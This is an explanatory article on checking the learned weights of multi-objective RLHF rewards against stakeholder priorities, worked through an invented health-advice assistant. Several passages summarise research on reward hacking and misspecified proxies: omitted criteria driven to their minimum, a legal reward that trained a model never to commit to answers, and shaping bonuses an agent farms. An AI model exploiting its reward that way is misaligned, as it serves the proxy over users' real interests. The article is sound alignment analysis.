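# Validating learned reward weights against stakeholder preferences

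## What reward weights are and what it means to validate them

Reward weights are the numbers that set how much each part of a reward counts when developers train an AI system by reinforcement learning. During training, the system produces an answer or takes an action, a scoring procedure assigns that output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour with high rewards more likely. The way of answering or acting that the system ends up with is its policy. Developers can write a reward with exactly the priorities they want and still get a policy with different ones.

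Most systems have to do well at several things at once. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want electricity, water for irrigation and no floods. The usual way to get one reward out of several aims is to score each aim separately, multiply each score by a weight, and add up:

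R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn

Each r is a reward component, one separately scored part of the reward, and each w is the weight on that component. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with several rewards, describes this weighting as a common way to encode priorities. The weighting can take a single line of code. A sample configuration in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has two components, correctness and format, with weights of 1.0 and 0.5.

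The sum relies on an assumption called the additive model, that overall value is a weighted sum of separate component values. Under this assumption, an extra point of safety is worth the same in an excellent answer as in a terrible one. Hayes and colleagues argue that some human preferences do not fit this model. By contrast, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) discusses the "reward hypothesis" of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, according to which all goals amount to maximising the expected total of one scalar signal. Someone who accepts this hypothesis still has to find the right signal, and they need weights if they build it from components.

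The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example. A health-advice assistant answers questions from the public, and its reward has three components, accuracy, safety and brevity, each scored from 0 to 10. The learned weights are 0.50 for accuracy, 0.20 for safety and 0.30 for brevity. An answer that scores 9 for accuracy, 4 for safety and 5 for brevity gets a reward of 4.5 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 6.8. A more careful answer that scores 7, 9 and 6 gets 3.5 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.1, so training favours the careful answer even though it is less accurate and accuracy has the largest weight.

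Validating the weights means checking them against the priorities of the stakeholders, the people whose priorities the system should reflect. Here, the stakeholders are doctors, patients and anyone else affected by the advice. A criterion is anything a stakeholder cares about when judging the system, whether or not any component of the reward measures it.

### Where learned weights come from

A learned weight is a multiplier fitted to data, most often human judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank outputs, and developers aggregate the rankings, train a reward model to score any output the way the annotators would, and use its scores as the reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) spells out the usual statistical assumption that an annotator is more likely to choose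 the response with the higher reward, and that choices get noisier as the gap in reward shrinks. Fitting a reward model that works from component scores yields weights directly, but a model that maps the text to a single number has only implicit weights, which someone has to recover.

Weights can also be inferred from how people act. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a portfolio manager who knows that profit matters more to her than risk but doesn't know whether the weight should be 0.7 or 0.8. Their method trains an agent under many different weightings, records the reward each weighting produces on each objective, and then trains a neural network to predict the weights from those rewards. The demonstrators in their experiments were also trained agents, so the results don't show how well the method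 infers a person's weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that each expert has their own weights, so two experts can act differently in the same situation and both be acting sensibly.

The third source is the training run, and here the word "weight" starts to be misleading. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. One of their methods starts with equal weights and shifts weight towards whichever objective has the most room to improve and most helps the others. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. It fell because the model quickly learned to be concise, not because anyone had decided that conciseness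 mattered less. Comparing that 0.2 with a survey of users and reporting a disagreement would therefore be a mistake.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) mentions that a weight can also encode confidence in a reward model, which is not a preference. A developer who cares a great deal about safety but distrusts the safety scorer might turn its weight down. It is therefore worth asking the developers what they meant the weight to do before comparing it with stakeholder preferences.

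Many reward weights aren't based on any particular person's or group's preferences. In one medical experiment, *RVPO* (2026) uses a rubric, a list of written criteria that a grader uses to mark each response. An AI system generated the priority weights for these criteria, such as 1.0 for an "Essential" criterion and 0.3 for an "Optional" one. No patient or doctor supplied the weights, so someone would have to check whether they are reasonable.

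### Three things "validation" can mean

People use "validate" for at least three different checks: whether the weights describe the training data, whether those data represent the stakeholders, and whether the stakeholders, once they understand what the weights do, would endorse them.

Fit to the data is the easiest of the three to test, but a good fit doesn't settle the other two questions. Developers hold back some of the human comparisons and count how often the reward picks the response that the human picked. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) cites accuracy above 95% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but warns that the preference data may have given those models social biases that nobody has looked for. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise notes that high accuracy on data of the same kind does not guarantee good behaviour after training. Held-out data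 come from the same raters as the training data, so both sets reflect any quirks of those raters. Suppose everyone who rated the health assistant was in a hurry and liked short answers. A weight of 0.30 on brevity could then predict the held-out choices well and still serve a patient with a complicated condition badly.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* defines a dataset as representative if, for every pair of alternatives, the share of judgments favouring one over the other is the same in the data as in the population. This condition is hard to meet, and it assumes that every annotator's judgments reflect a stable set of values.

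Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, think this often fails. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. Annotators may also interpret a word differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, the average of their ratings describes neither view. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators in their tests on two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The filtered verdicts are not necessarily right, but the changes show how much a majority view can depend on inconsistent annotators. The researchers accept that annotators probably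 do have real preferences where one response is plainly better than another. They are more worried about value-laden judgments, and how much safety to give up for a shorter answer looks like one of these.

Who should be in the data depends on the annotators' role, which is the question Coyne addresses. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgment to new cases, and the right test is then whether they agree with answers the designers wrote. They may be supplying evidence about a fact, in which case expertise matters. Or they may have some authority to decide, as representatives of a wider public. High agreement between annotators is reassuring when they are judging a fact, but irrelevant when they represent a public that disagrees. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each on its own terms. For the health assistant, that would plausibly mean asking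 clinicians whether a dosage is correct and giving patients a real say in how much brevity should count.

Endorsement is a separate question, because people can reject a weight that accurately summarises their own choices. Ghafouri and colleagues review evidence that people often build preferences on the spot from whatever is salient. For example, they choose differently when "90% survival" is presented as "10% mortality". A rater who made two hundred snap comparisons may be surprised by the weights inferred from them. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis*, a guide to decisions with several objectives, treats the weighting exercise as a way for people to reach coherent preferences, and doesn't assume they have them at the start. But an exercise that helps people form a view can also push them towards a particular one. Hayes and colleagues point out that people change their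 minds about trade-offs, so a weight they endorse now may not be one they endorse later.

### Whose judgment a weight expresses

Hayes and colleagues give the main argument against leaving the weights to engineers. In the workflow they criticise, an engineer puts a large penalty on floods, a positive reward on electricity and a negative reward on unmet demand for irrigation, trains the system, looks at what it does, and adjusts the rewards until the behaviour seems acceptable. Each adjustment relies on a guess about how it will change behaviour, which is a hard technical question because doubling the reward for power need not double the power produced. It also relies on an assumption about how much flood risk a unit of electricity is worth. The government or the people downstream should decide that, but the workflow puts "decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers". The engineer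 also stops at the first policy that seems good enough, so nobody sees the alternatives that the decision makers might have preferred. Hayes and colleagues would rather compute a range of policies, each the best under some way of valuing the objectives, and let the decision makers choose among them.

Learning the weights from data only partly removes engineers' influence over them. No engineer picks a value such as 0.50, but engineers still choose the components and the scoring scales, and they usually choose the raters and write their instructions too.

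One could defend this using Coyne's extension model, in which the designers only want annotators to copy the designers' judgment and may overrule any annotator who gets it wrong. That defense seems fine for something like a product's tone of voice, but it is much less convincing for how much medical risk a stranger should run in exchange for a shorter answer. Hayes and colleagues restrict their claim to decisions of significant importance, which surely include health advice.

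### A weight means nothing without its scale

Suppose the developers of the health assistant score safety on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. To keep every reward the same, they must cut the safety weight from 0.20 to 0.02 and leave the other weights unchanged. The assistant's priorities stay the same, but anyone reading only the weights would conclude that safety had become much less important. *Multi-criteria analysis* illustrates this with temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit both include the range from 0 to 100, but a Celsius degree is nine-fifths as large as a Fahrenheit degree.

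Differences in reward scale cause trouble in real training runs. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward between 0 and 1 with another whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. Simply adding the two before normalising made the second dominate the training signal by roughly a factor of ten. Scores from a reward model are even less reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* summarises an argument that, because such models are trained on pairwise comparisons, only the order of their scores is trustworthy and the size of the gap between two scores may mean nothing.

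Standardising scores can cancel out a weight. The standard version of *RVPO* multiplies each pass-or-fail mark by its weight, then standardises each criterion separately by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The weight scales the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so it cancels, and an "Essential" criterion no longer counts for more than an "Optional" one.

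Two quantities make weights interpretable. The first is the trade-off rate, the number of points of one component that are worth one point of another, which equals the ratio of their per-unit weights. For the health assistant, one point of accuracy is worth 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 points of safety. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, similarly defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for a loss on another. A doctor can have an opinion about this rate, provided she knows what a point of safety stands for.

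The trade-off rate doesn't account for how much the responses differ. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) illustrates this with a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, safety should have a low weight because it can't help them choose. A component's reference range is the difference between its best and worst scores among the responses being compared. Its range-adjusted weight is its per-unit weight multiplied by its reference range, then divided by the sum of these products across all components so that the weights sum to one.

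The health assistant's responses run from 6 to 9 on accuracy, from 2 to 10 on safety and from 3 to 8 on brevity:

| Component | Learned weight | Reference range | Weight × range | Range-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Brevity | 0.30 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Safety can contribute up to 1.6 points to the reward gap between two of these responses, and accuracy up to 1.5, even though their raw weights are 0.20 and 0.50. A stakeholder who objected that these weights put accuracy far above safety would be wrong about this set of responses.

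One weakness of range-adjusted weights is that they depend on the extreme scores. If only one response scored 2 on safety and the next worst scored 5, dropping the lowest would shrink the safety range to 5, change the products to 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and lower safety's share from 0.35 to 0.25, though no weight has changed. So the set of responses has to stay fixed throughout the comparison, and stakeholders need to know the ranges when they give their views. Even then, they may not use the ranges properly. In the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people adjusted their weights for a change of range by less than the theory requires.

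### The order of the work

1. List the stakeholders' criteria and match them to the reward components, noting any criterion that no component measures.
2. Recover the learned weights and fix the reference ranges.
3. Elicit weights from experts and other stakeholders over the same ranges, by asking them directly or by analysing choices they make.
4. Combine the answers, without hiding serious disagreement inside an average.
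5. Compare the learned weights with the elicited ones.
6. Where they differ, find the cause before changing anything.
7. Train the system and test whether its policy follows the agreed priorities.

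## Matching stakeholder criteria to reward components

Learned weights can be meaningfully compared with elicited ones only when both sets cover the same things. Suppose a patient divides 100 points among the things she wants from the health assistant, giving 40 to "tells me when to see a doctor" and 20 each to accuracy, safety and brevity, but the reward has no component for advice about seeing a doctor. If the developers compare her 0.20 for accuracy with the range-adjusted learned weight of 0.33, they will conclude that the reward overrates accuracy. If they instead drop the criterion they can't match and rescale the others, her weights become 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33, nearly identical to the learned 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33. They would then report excellent agreement even though the reward omits her top priority.

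*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a 2022 taxonomy by Pan and colleagues that divides faulty rewards into misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. Misweighting means that the reward covers the right things in the wrong proportions. An ontological error replaces the quantity people care about with a different one, and a scope error measures the right quantity over too narrow a domain. Comparing weights can find misweighting, but someone has to check for the other two errors beforehand.

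### Building the matching table

Stakeholders should list their criteria before they see the reward components. People who have just read "accuracy, safety, brevity" will probably discuss those three and overlook other criteria. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed members of the public about who should get a donated kidney. They asked which facts about a patient should matter before they suggested any themselves. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) followed the same order in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, a study of a German university's energy supply. They drew objectives from stakeholder interviews before generating any options, arranged them from broad to specific, and assigned a measure to each of the most specific ones. They point out that stakeholders often judge energy plans on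 objectives that are missing from the output of energy models.

Breaking broad criteria into specific ones is also useful for rewards. A "trustworthy" assistant could be one that gives correct doses, admits when it is unsure, or doesn't push a product, and each of these might need a different reward component.

Each criterion then needs a worst case and a best case. Drug assessors do this with numbers. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, convert a drug's performance x on each criterion to a value between 0 and 1:

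u = (x − worst) / (best − worst)

For a chatbot, a written description of the worst and best cases is often enough, as long as two people reading it would picture roughly the same answers. The developers can write an answer that fits each case and run the component's scorer on both. If the scores are the same, the component doesn't measure that criterion, even if the two share a name.

For the invented health assistant, suppose the training code also pays a small fixed bonus for answers with headings and bullet points, on top of the three weighted components. The table might look like this:

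| Criterion | Worst case | Best case | Component | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are right | A wrong dose | Every claim agrees with current guidance | Accuracy | Match |
| Following the advice won't hurt me | A dangerous drug combination | No foreseeable harm | Safety | Match, but perhaps a veto |
| It doesn't waste my time | A page of padding | Only what I need | Brevity | Match |
| Tells me when to see a doctor | Silence about an emergency | Names the warning signs and how soon to go | None | Unmeasured |
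| None | | | Formatting bonus | No criterion |

Stakeholder criteria and reward components can fail to match in five ways: a criterion has no component, a component has no criterion, several components correspond to one criterion, a component measures its criterion badly, or a criterion doesn't fit a weighted sum.

### Criteria that no component measures

To check whether a missing criterion matters, the developers can ask stakeholders to compare two answers that score equally on every component. Only one of the answers should say when to see a doctor. If stakeholders reliably prefer the answer with this advice, the reward omits something they care about.

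*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective includes only J of the L attributes of the world that a person cares about, with J smaller than L. The person always prefers more of each attribute, and the robot's objective always increases with each attribute it includes. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot eventually can't raise one without lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value, and the robot continues until its objective is as high as possible.

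The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the minimum is. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the person ends up below any given level of utility, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the robot optimises it. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set, which means roughly that any big enough change to the world is either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this to hold, since trades that were worthwhile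 at the start stop being worthwhile. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens when they reward any other pair of attributes.

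For the health assistant, the direction of this result is more convincing than its size. An answer has limited space, and the brevity component reduces it further, so training could well remove advice about seeing a doctor. But the harm from one answer is bounded, and developers don't usually optimise a reward without limit.

Two later papers bear on how much damage to expect. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that a system responds partly to the reward and partly to what people really want. If λ is the share that comes from the reward, r is the reward's weight on some quality and w is its true weight, they define a distortion index:

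- D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ) for a quality the reward measures
- D = 1 − λ for a quality it doesn't measure

Unmeasured qualities therefore always have the lowest index, and Wang and Huang prove that they get no more effort than under a perfect objective, and usually less. Their remedy starts like a matching table, with a list of all the qualities that matter and estimates of r and w for each. Both weights need the range adjustment before anyone takes their ratio. Wang and Huang also allow for an omitted quality to improve along with a measured one. For example, if the safety scorer marks down answers that miss an emergency, the model will also give some advice about seeing a doctor. The paper is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that the index predicts how a real system goes wrong.

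Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about very capable systems. They argue that making a fixed, outcome-based reward safe would take an impractical amount of information about human preferences, because developers can patch any failure they have found but can't list every possible failure in advance. Their main theorem makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, though they partly relax it. They also prove that an imperfect reward can still do better than the status quo if the system optimises it only moderately. This second result seems to me more relevant to a health chatbot.

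### Components that no stakeholder asked for

The formatting bonus has the opposite problem. The developers can show stakeholders pairs of answers that differ only in layout. If the stakeholders have no preference, there is no criterion that supports the bonus. Before deleting it, the developers should find out why it is there. Headings might make long answers easier to read, a criterion the stakeholders forgot to list, or a fixed layout might help an automatic grader find the part it has to grade.

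Rules that developers write often match stakeholder criteria only indirectly. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a reward built from simple statements about a response, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology. OpenAI fits the weights on these statements to a small set of examples with known ideal behaviour. Few users would list "contains a short apology" as a criterion, but many would want the assistant to refuse politely, so it would be reasonable to enter the apology in the table as a measure of politeness.

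Shaping rewards need more care. Developers add these extra rewards for intermediate progress because a system learns slowly if it is rewarded only at the end. Suppose the health assistant earns a bonus for each clarifying question, because good questions tend to lead to good advice. Patients don't want questions for their own sake, and the bonus may lead the assistant to keep asking questions and never give advice.

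*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an extreme example of how a small error in the reward can keep an agent from the real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The faulty reward is correct everywhere except at one intermediate step, where it gives M/20. An agent that stays at that step receives M/20 every turn, which is a better average than an occasional M, so it never goes on to the goal. The example depends on the long wait, and a small bonus might be harmless in a task without one.

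Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the change, after discounting, in some fixed score for how promising the situation is. Going backwards then subtracts as much reward as going forwards added. To check a shaping reward, one can let the system make some progress, undo it and return to where it started, then add up the shaping rewards. Apart from the effect of discounting, the total should be zero. A bonus for each question fails this check because the assistant can ask the same question twice and collect the bonus twice. A shaping reward that passes can stay out of the comparison with stakeholders' weights.

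### Duplicate components and poor proxies

Sometimes several components measure one criterion. Suppose the assistant's safety component were two scorers, one for doses and one for drug combinations, each with a weight of 0.10. Either weight alone would look far too small next to what stakeholders say about safety. The developers should add the two weighted scores for each answer and compare the total with the criterion.

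They also have to take the reference range from that total, because the answer with the worst dose may have no problem with drug combinations. If both scorers run from 2 to 10 and each has a weight of 0.1, adding their separate contributions gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. But if the lowest total in the sample comes from an answer that scores 2 on one and 6 on the other, and the best answer scores 10 on both, the total runs from 0.8 to 2.0 and safety contributes only 1.2.

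Correlation between two scores suggests duplication but doesn't prove it, since accurate answers also tend to be safe. Asking stakeholders whether they would still care about one score if the other were perfect is a better test. Correlated components also make fitted weights less reliable, and stakeholders tend to give too much weight to a criterion that appears twice on their list.

A component can also have the right name but measure the wrong thing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) counts this as a form of proxy error, along with omitting a requirement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning reward that depended on surface features of an answer and didn't penalize refusing to commit, so the best policy under it was never to commit to an answer. The trained model moved toward that policy on every task, and its reward rose while its correctness didn't.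 A safety scorer that counted warnings would have the same flaw, since an answer containing only warnings would get full marks without helping anyone.

Developers can check a component by having stakeholders rate a sample of answers directly on the criterion and seeing how closely the component follows their ratings. They should repeat the check on answers from the trained system. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains that an error which is rare before training can become common afterwards, because training favours whatever scores well. The same paper notes that a single number can rank answers perfectly for a particular task, so a crude score isn't always a bad one.

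### Criteria that don't fit a weighted sum

The hardest mismatch to fix occurs when a criterion has a suitable reward component but people don't use the criterion additively. Interviews by Keswani and colleagues are good evidence that this happens. They recruited 20 people in the United States in 2024 and asked them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. After an open question about relevant features, each participant chose between two patients three times, explaining their reasons aloud.

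The profiles listed six features: years of life the patient would gain, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes. The first choice made each participant trade off two features they had called relevant. The other two choices were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. Participants in this group also split on both, with 14 of 20 choosing the same patient in one and 12 of 20 in the other.

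Half of the participants applied a threshold to some feature or used it in another non-linear way. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, so a second child made no difference. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only once it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two said dependents mattered only if either the dependents or the patient was young. Four participants changed their minds about something during the interview.

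A weighted sum can accommodate some of this. If everyone considers only whether someone has dependents, not how many, the developers can score that feature 0 or 1. But participants disagreed about where the thresholds were, so a single scoring scale would misrepresent some of their views. A weight that depends on another feature is a harder problem because rescaling a single feature can't capture it.

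One participant put years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within two years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, patient B would gain 12 and has one, and patient C would gain 14 and has none. Someone who applied the rule strictly would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of weights can reproduce those choices, because a weighted sum gives each patient a single score, and A can't score higher than B, and B higher than C, if C scores higher than A.

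There is also some evidence for weights. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants picked "assign weights to the features and add them up" as closest to their own, although they could say which features mattered more but not give exact numbers. Keswani and colleagues also acknowledge that three choices per person are few and that people's stated reasons may differ from their real ones. They didn't test how well a weighted sum would have predicted the choices, and it might have done quite well. But the interviews do establish that a good prediction wouldn't show that people were reasoning with fixed weights.

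For the health assistant, this matters most when a criterion is a veto. An answer that scores 9 for accuracy, 2 for safety and 8 for brevity gets a reward of 4.5 + 0.4 + 2.4 = 7.3. The careful answer from earlier, with scores of 7, 9 and 6, gets 7.1. Training would favour the dangerous answer, and a doctor who considers dangerous answers unacceptable, however accurate, would be right to object.

Drug assessment has the same problem, since a weighted sum can recommend a drug with almost no benefit or an extreme risk. Menzies and colleagues compare the weighted sum with alternatives, including a product model that raises each scaled value u to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With the range-adjusted weights as powers, the careful answer scores about 0.56 and the dangerous one scores 0, because its safety is at the bottom of the range. In their simulations, the product model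 gave more intuitive recommendations than the weighted sum in most scenarios. But it gives a zero to whichever answer is worst in the sample, even if every answer is safe, so the zero point has to be a level that stakeholders find unacceptable. The weights also can't be compared directly with weights from a sum, because they mean something different as powers.

A criterion can interact with features of the request as well as features of the response. In OpenAI's scheme, complying is ideal for a harmless request and unacceptable for a request for help with violence, so a single weight on compliance across all requests would make no sense.

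An evaluator can detect all three patterns by asking stakeholders a few questions. To find a veto, the evaluator asks whether any gain elsewhere would make up for the worst case. To find a threshold, the evaluator asks how much accuracy would make up for a fall in safety from 10 to 8, and then from 4 to 2. Under the reward's formula, the two amounts should be equal. To find an interaction, the evaluator shows two answers with equal safety and asks which is better, then lowers the safety of both by the same amount and asks again. If the preference flips, the value of the other components depends on safety.

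### The residual test

Matched pairs test one criterion on a few answers. A regression can check whether an unmeasured criterion matters across a whole sample. Suppose stakeholders rate 200 of the assistant's answers overall from 0 to 10, and other people, who haven't seen those ratings, note whether each answer says when to see a doctor. The developers then fit:

overall rating = a + b1·accuracy + b2·safety + b3·brevity + residual

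The residual is the part of the rating that the component scores don't explain. Suppose 80 answers contain the advice and have an average residual of +0.6, while the other 120 average −0.4. Relative to what the components predict, stakeholders rated answers with the advice one point higher than answers without it. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of that gap is about 0.29, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

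The gap probably understates the effect. If safer answers also tend to include the advice, the regression attributes some of the advice's value to safety. When the component scores explain half of the variation in whether the advice is present, the gap in the residuals shows only half of the true effect, which here would be two points. Adding the criterion to the regression alongside the components corrects this.

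A positive result has other possible explanations. If the safety scorer is poor, advice about seeing a doctor may predict the residuals only because it is a better sign of safety than the safety score. A threshold or an interaction among the existing components can also leave a pattern in the residuals. The regression tests only criteria that somebody has thought of, so reading the answers with the largest residuals and asking the raters what the scores missed can help find others.

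A negative result is easy to misread when the criterion hardly varies. If only 4 of the 200 answers contained the advice, the standard error would be about 1.0, and the test could easily miss a real one-point effect. If all 200 contained it, the regression couldn't estimate its value, because the constant a would absorb the effect. This could easily happen with an assistant that already gives the advice by default. The developers would find no effect and leave the reward unchanged, and further training for brevity could then remove the advice.

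The developers can avoid this by creating the variation themselves. They can take real answers, add or delete the sentence about seeing a doctor, and have different stakeholders rate the two versions. Some questions should be about problems where the advice matters, such as chest pain, because a sample of mostly minor complaints, such as chapped lips, would make the advice look worthless.

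## Recovering the weights a reward model has learned

Once the criteria and components match, the next step is to find out how much each component counts. If the developers have separate component scores and a set of human choices, they can recover the weights with a regression. Recovering the weights takes more work, and the results are less certain, when the reward model changes its weights from prompt to prompt or has no visible components.

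### Fitting weights to pairwise choices

Suppose raters compare pairs of the health assistant's answers, and every answer already has scores for accuracy, safety and brevity. For each pair, the evaluator subtracts answer B's scores from answer A's and fits a logistic model to the differences:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

z = b1·Δaccuracy + b2·Δsafety + b3·Δbrevity

Fitting means finding the coefficients b1, b2 and b3 that make the raters' choices most probable. Anything the two answers share, such as the difficulty of the question, cancels out in the subtraction. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, as the one underlying modern RLHF. It also works on stakeholders' choices, which a later section covers.

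Of the two answers from the first section, the careful one scores 7, 9 and 6, and the more accurate one scores 9, 4 and 5, so the differences are −2, +5 and +1. With coefficients of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, z is −1.0 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.3, and the model predicts that 57% of raters prefer the careful answer. With coefficients of 5, 2 and 3, z is 3 and the prediction is 95%. A point of accuracy is still worth 2.5 points of safety, and the only change is that raters choose more consistently.

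The data therefore identify the weights only up to a common scale. Each coefficient combines how much raters care about a component with how noisy their choices are, and more comparisons of this kind can't separate the two. Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 in both cases. Without this step, an evaluator who sees a safety coefficient of 1.0 for doctors and 0.5 for patients might conclude that doctors care twice as much about safety, when doctors may just be more consistent in all their choices.

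The formula often needs an extra term because raters may favour whichever answer they see first. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) handles this with a position coefficient. Its model also includes a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. The penalty makes predictions steadier, but it shrinks poorly measured coefficients the most, so a component can look unimportant because the data contained little information about it. Fitting the model with and without the penalty shows which weights it changes.

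Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate. They start with all non-negative weightings up to a fixed size equally likely, then after each new choice raise the probability of the weightings that predicted it. Large component scores can make z so large that one answer from a rater eliminates most of the weightings, so they rescale the components first. Anyone who does the same has to undo the rescaling before comparing the weights with anything else.

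Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, fitted weights to PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Each person scored up to four responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100, so the paper uses a linear regression with a separate constant for each conversation, which removes the effect of anything the responses in that conversation share. Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 rating points per standard deviation, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 0.05 for phrases expressing caution.

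Chen and colleagues also found that the count of cautious phrases in a response had almost no association with how safe people thought the response was. The near-zero weight on this count is therefore poor evidence of how much people cared about safety.

### Weights that change with the prompt

The right weight can depend on the request, as with compliance in OpenAI's safety rules. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model built to deal with this. ArmoRM is old by now but still a clear example of a reward model with visible components and weights that change with the request.

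ArmoRM scores each response on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and code readability. Wang and colleagues took these from existing datasets in which people or AI systems had rated responses, and trained one layer on top of a language model to predict the ratings. A gating network, which is a small neural network that reads only the prompt, then produces 19 weights. None can be negative, and they sum to one. The reward is the weighted sum:

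R = g1(prompt)·r1′ + g2(prompt)·r2′ + ... + g19(prompt)·r19′

Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on pairwise preferences using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the rest of ArmoRM frozen. They added a separate multiplier β for the overall scale, because weights that must sum to one can't also reflect how consistent the raters are. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size.

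Each r′ in the formula is an adjusted score. Most of the 19 objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, and because the gate can't produce negative weights, any mixture of them would have rewarded long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective:

ri′ = ri − λi·verbosity

They chose each λi so that, on a reference dataset, the adjusted score had zero rank correlation with verbosity.

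After this correction, the net weight on verbosity is the gate's own weight on it minus the sum of all the gi·λi. The gate's output alone would therefore show a weight of zero or more on verbosity, even if the reward penalises it heavily. The correction holds only on average over the reference data, so particular kinds of prompt can keep a bias towards length or acquire one against it. If some answers are longer because they include something useful, such as a list of warning signs, the correction removes part of the credit they deserve.

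ArmoRM also has near-duplicate objectives, such as helpfulness as rated by about 200 people in the United States and helpfulness as rated by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues kept these two separate because the judges and instructions differed. To compare ArmoRM with a stakeholder who treats helpfulness as a single objective, an evaluator would have to combine them, as in the matching table.

The natural next step is to average the gate's weights over many prompts, and this can be badly misleading. Imagine two gated versions of the health assistant's reward. In both, 80% of prompts concern minor complaints and 20% concern urgent symptoms. The weights are in the order accuracy, safety, brevity:

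| Version | Minor complaints | Urgent symptoms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.55, 0.10, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 |
| Y | 0.48, 0.24, 0.28 | 0.58, 0.04, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 |

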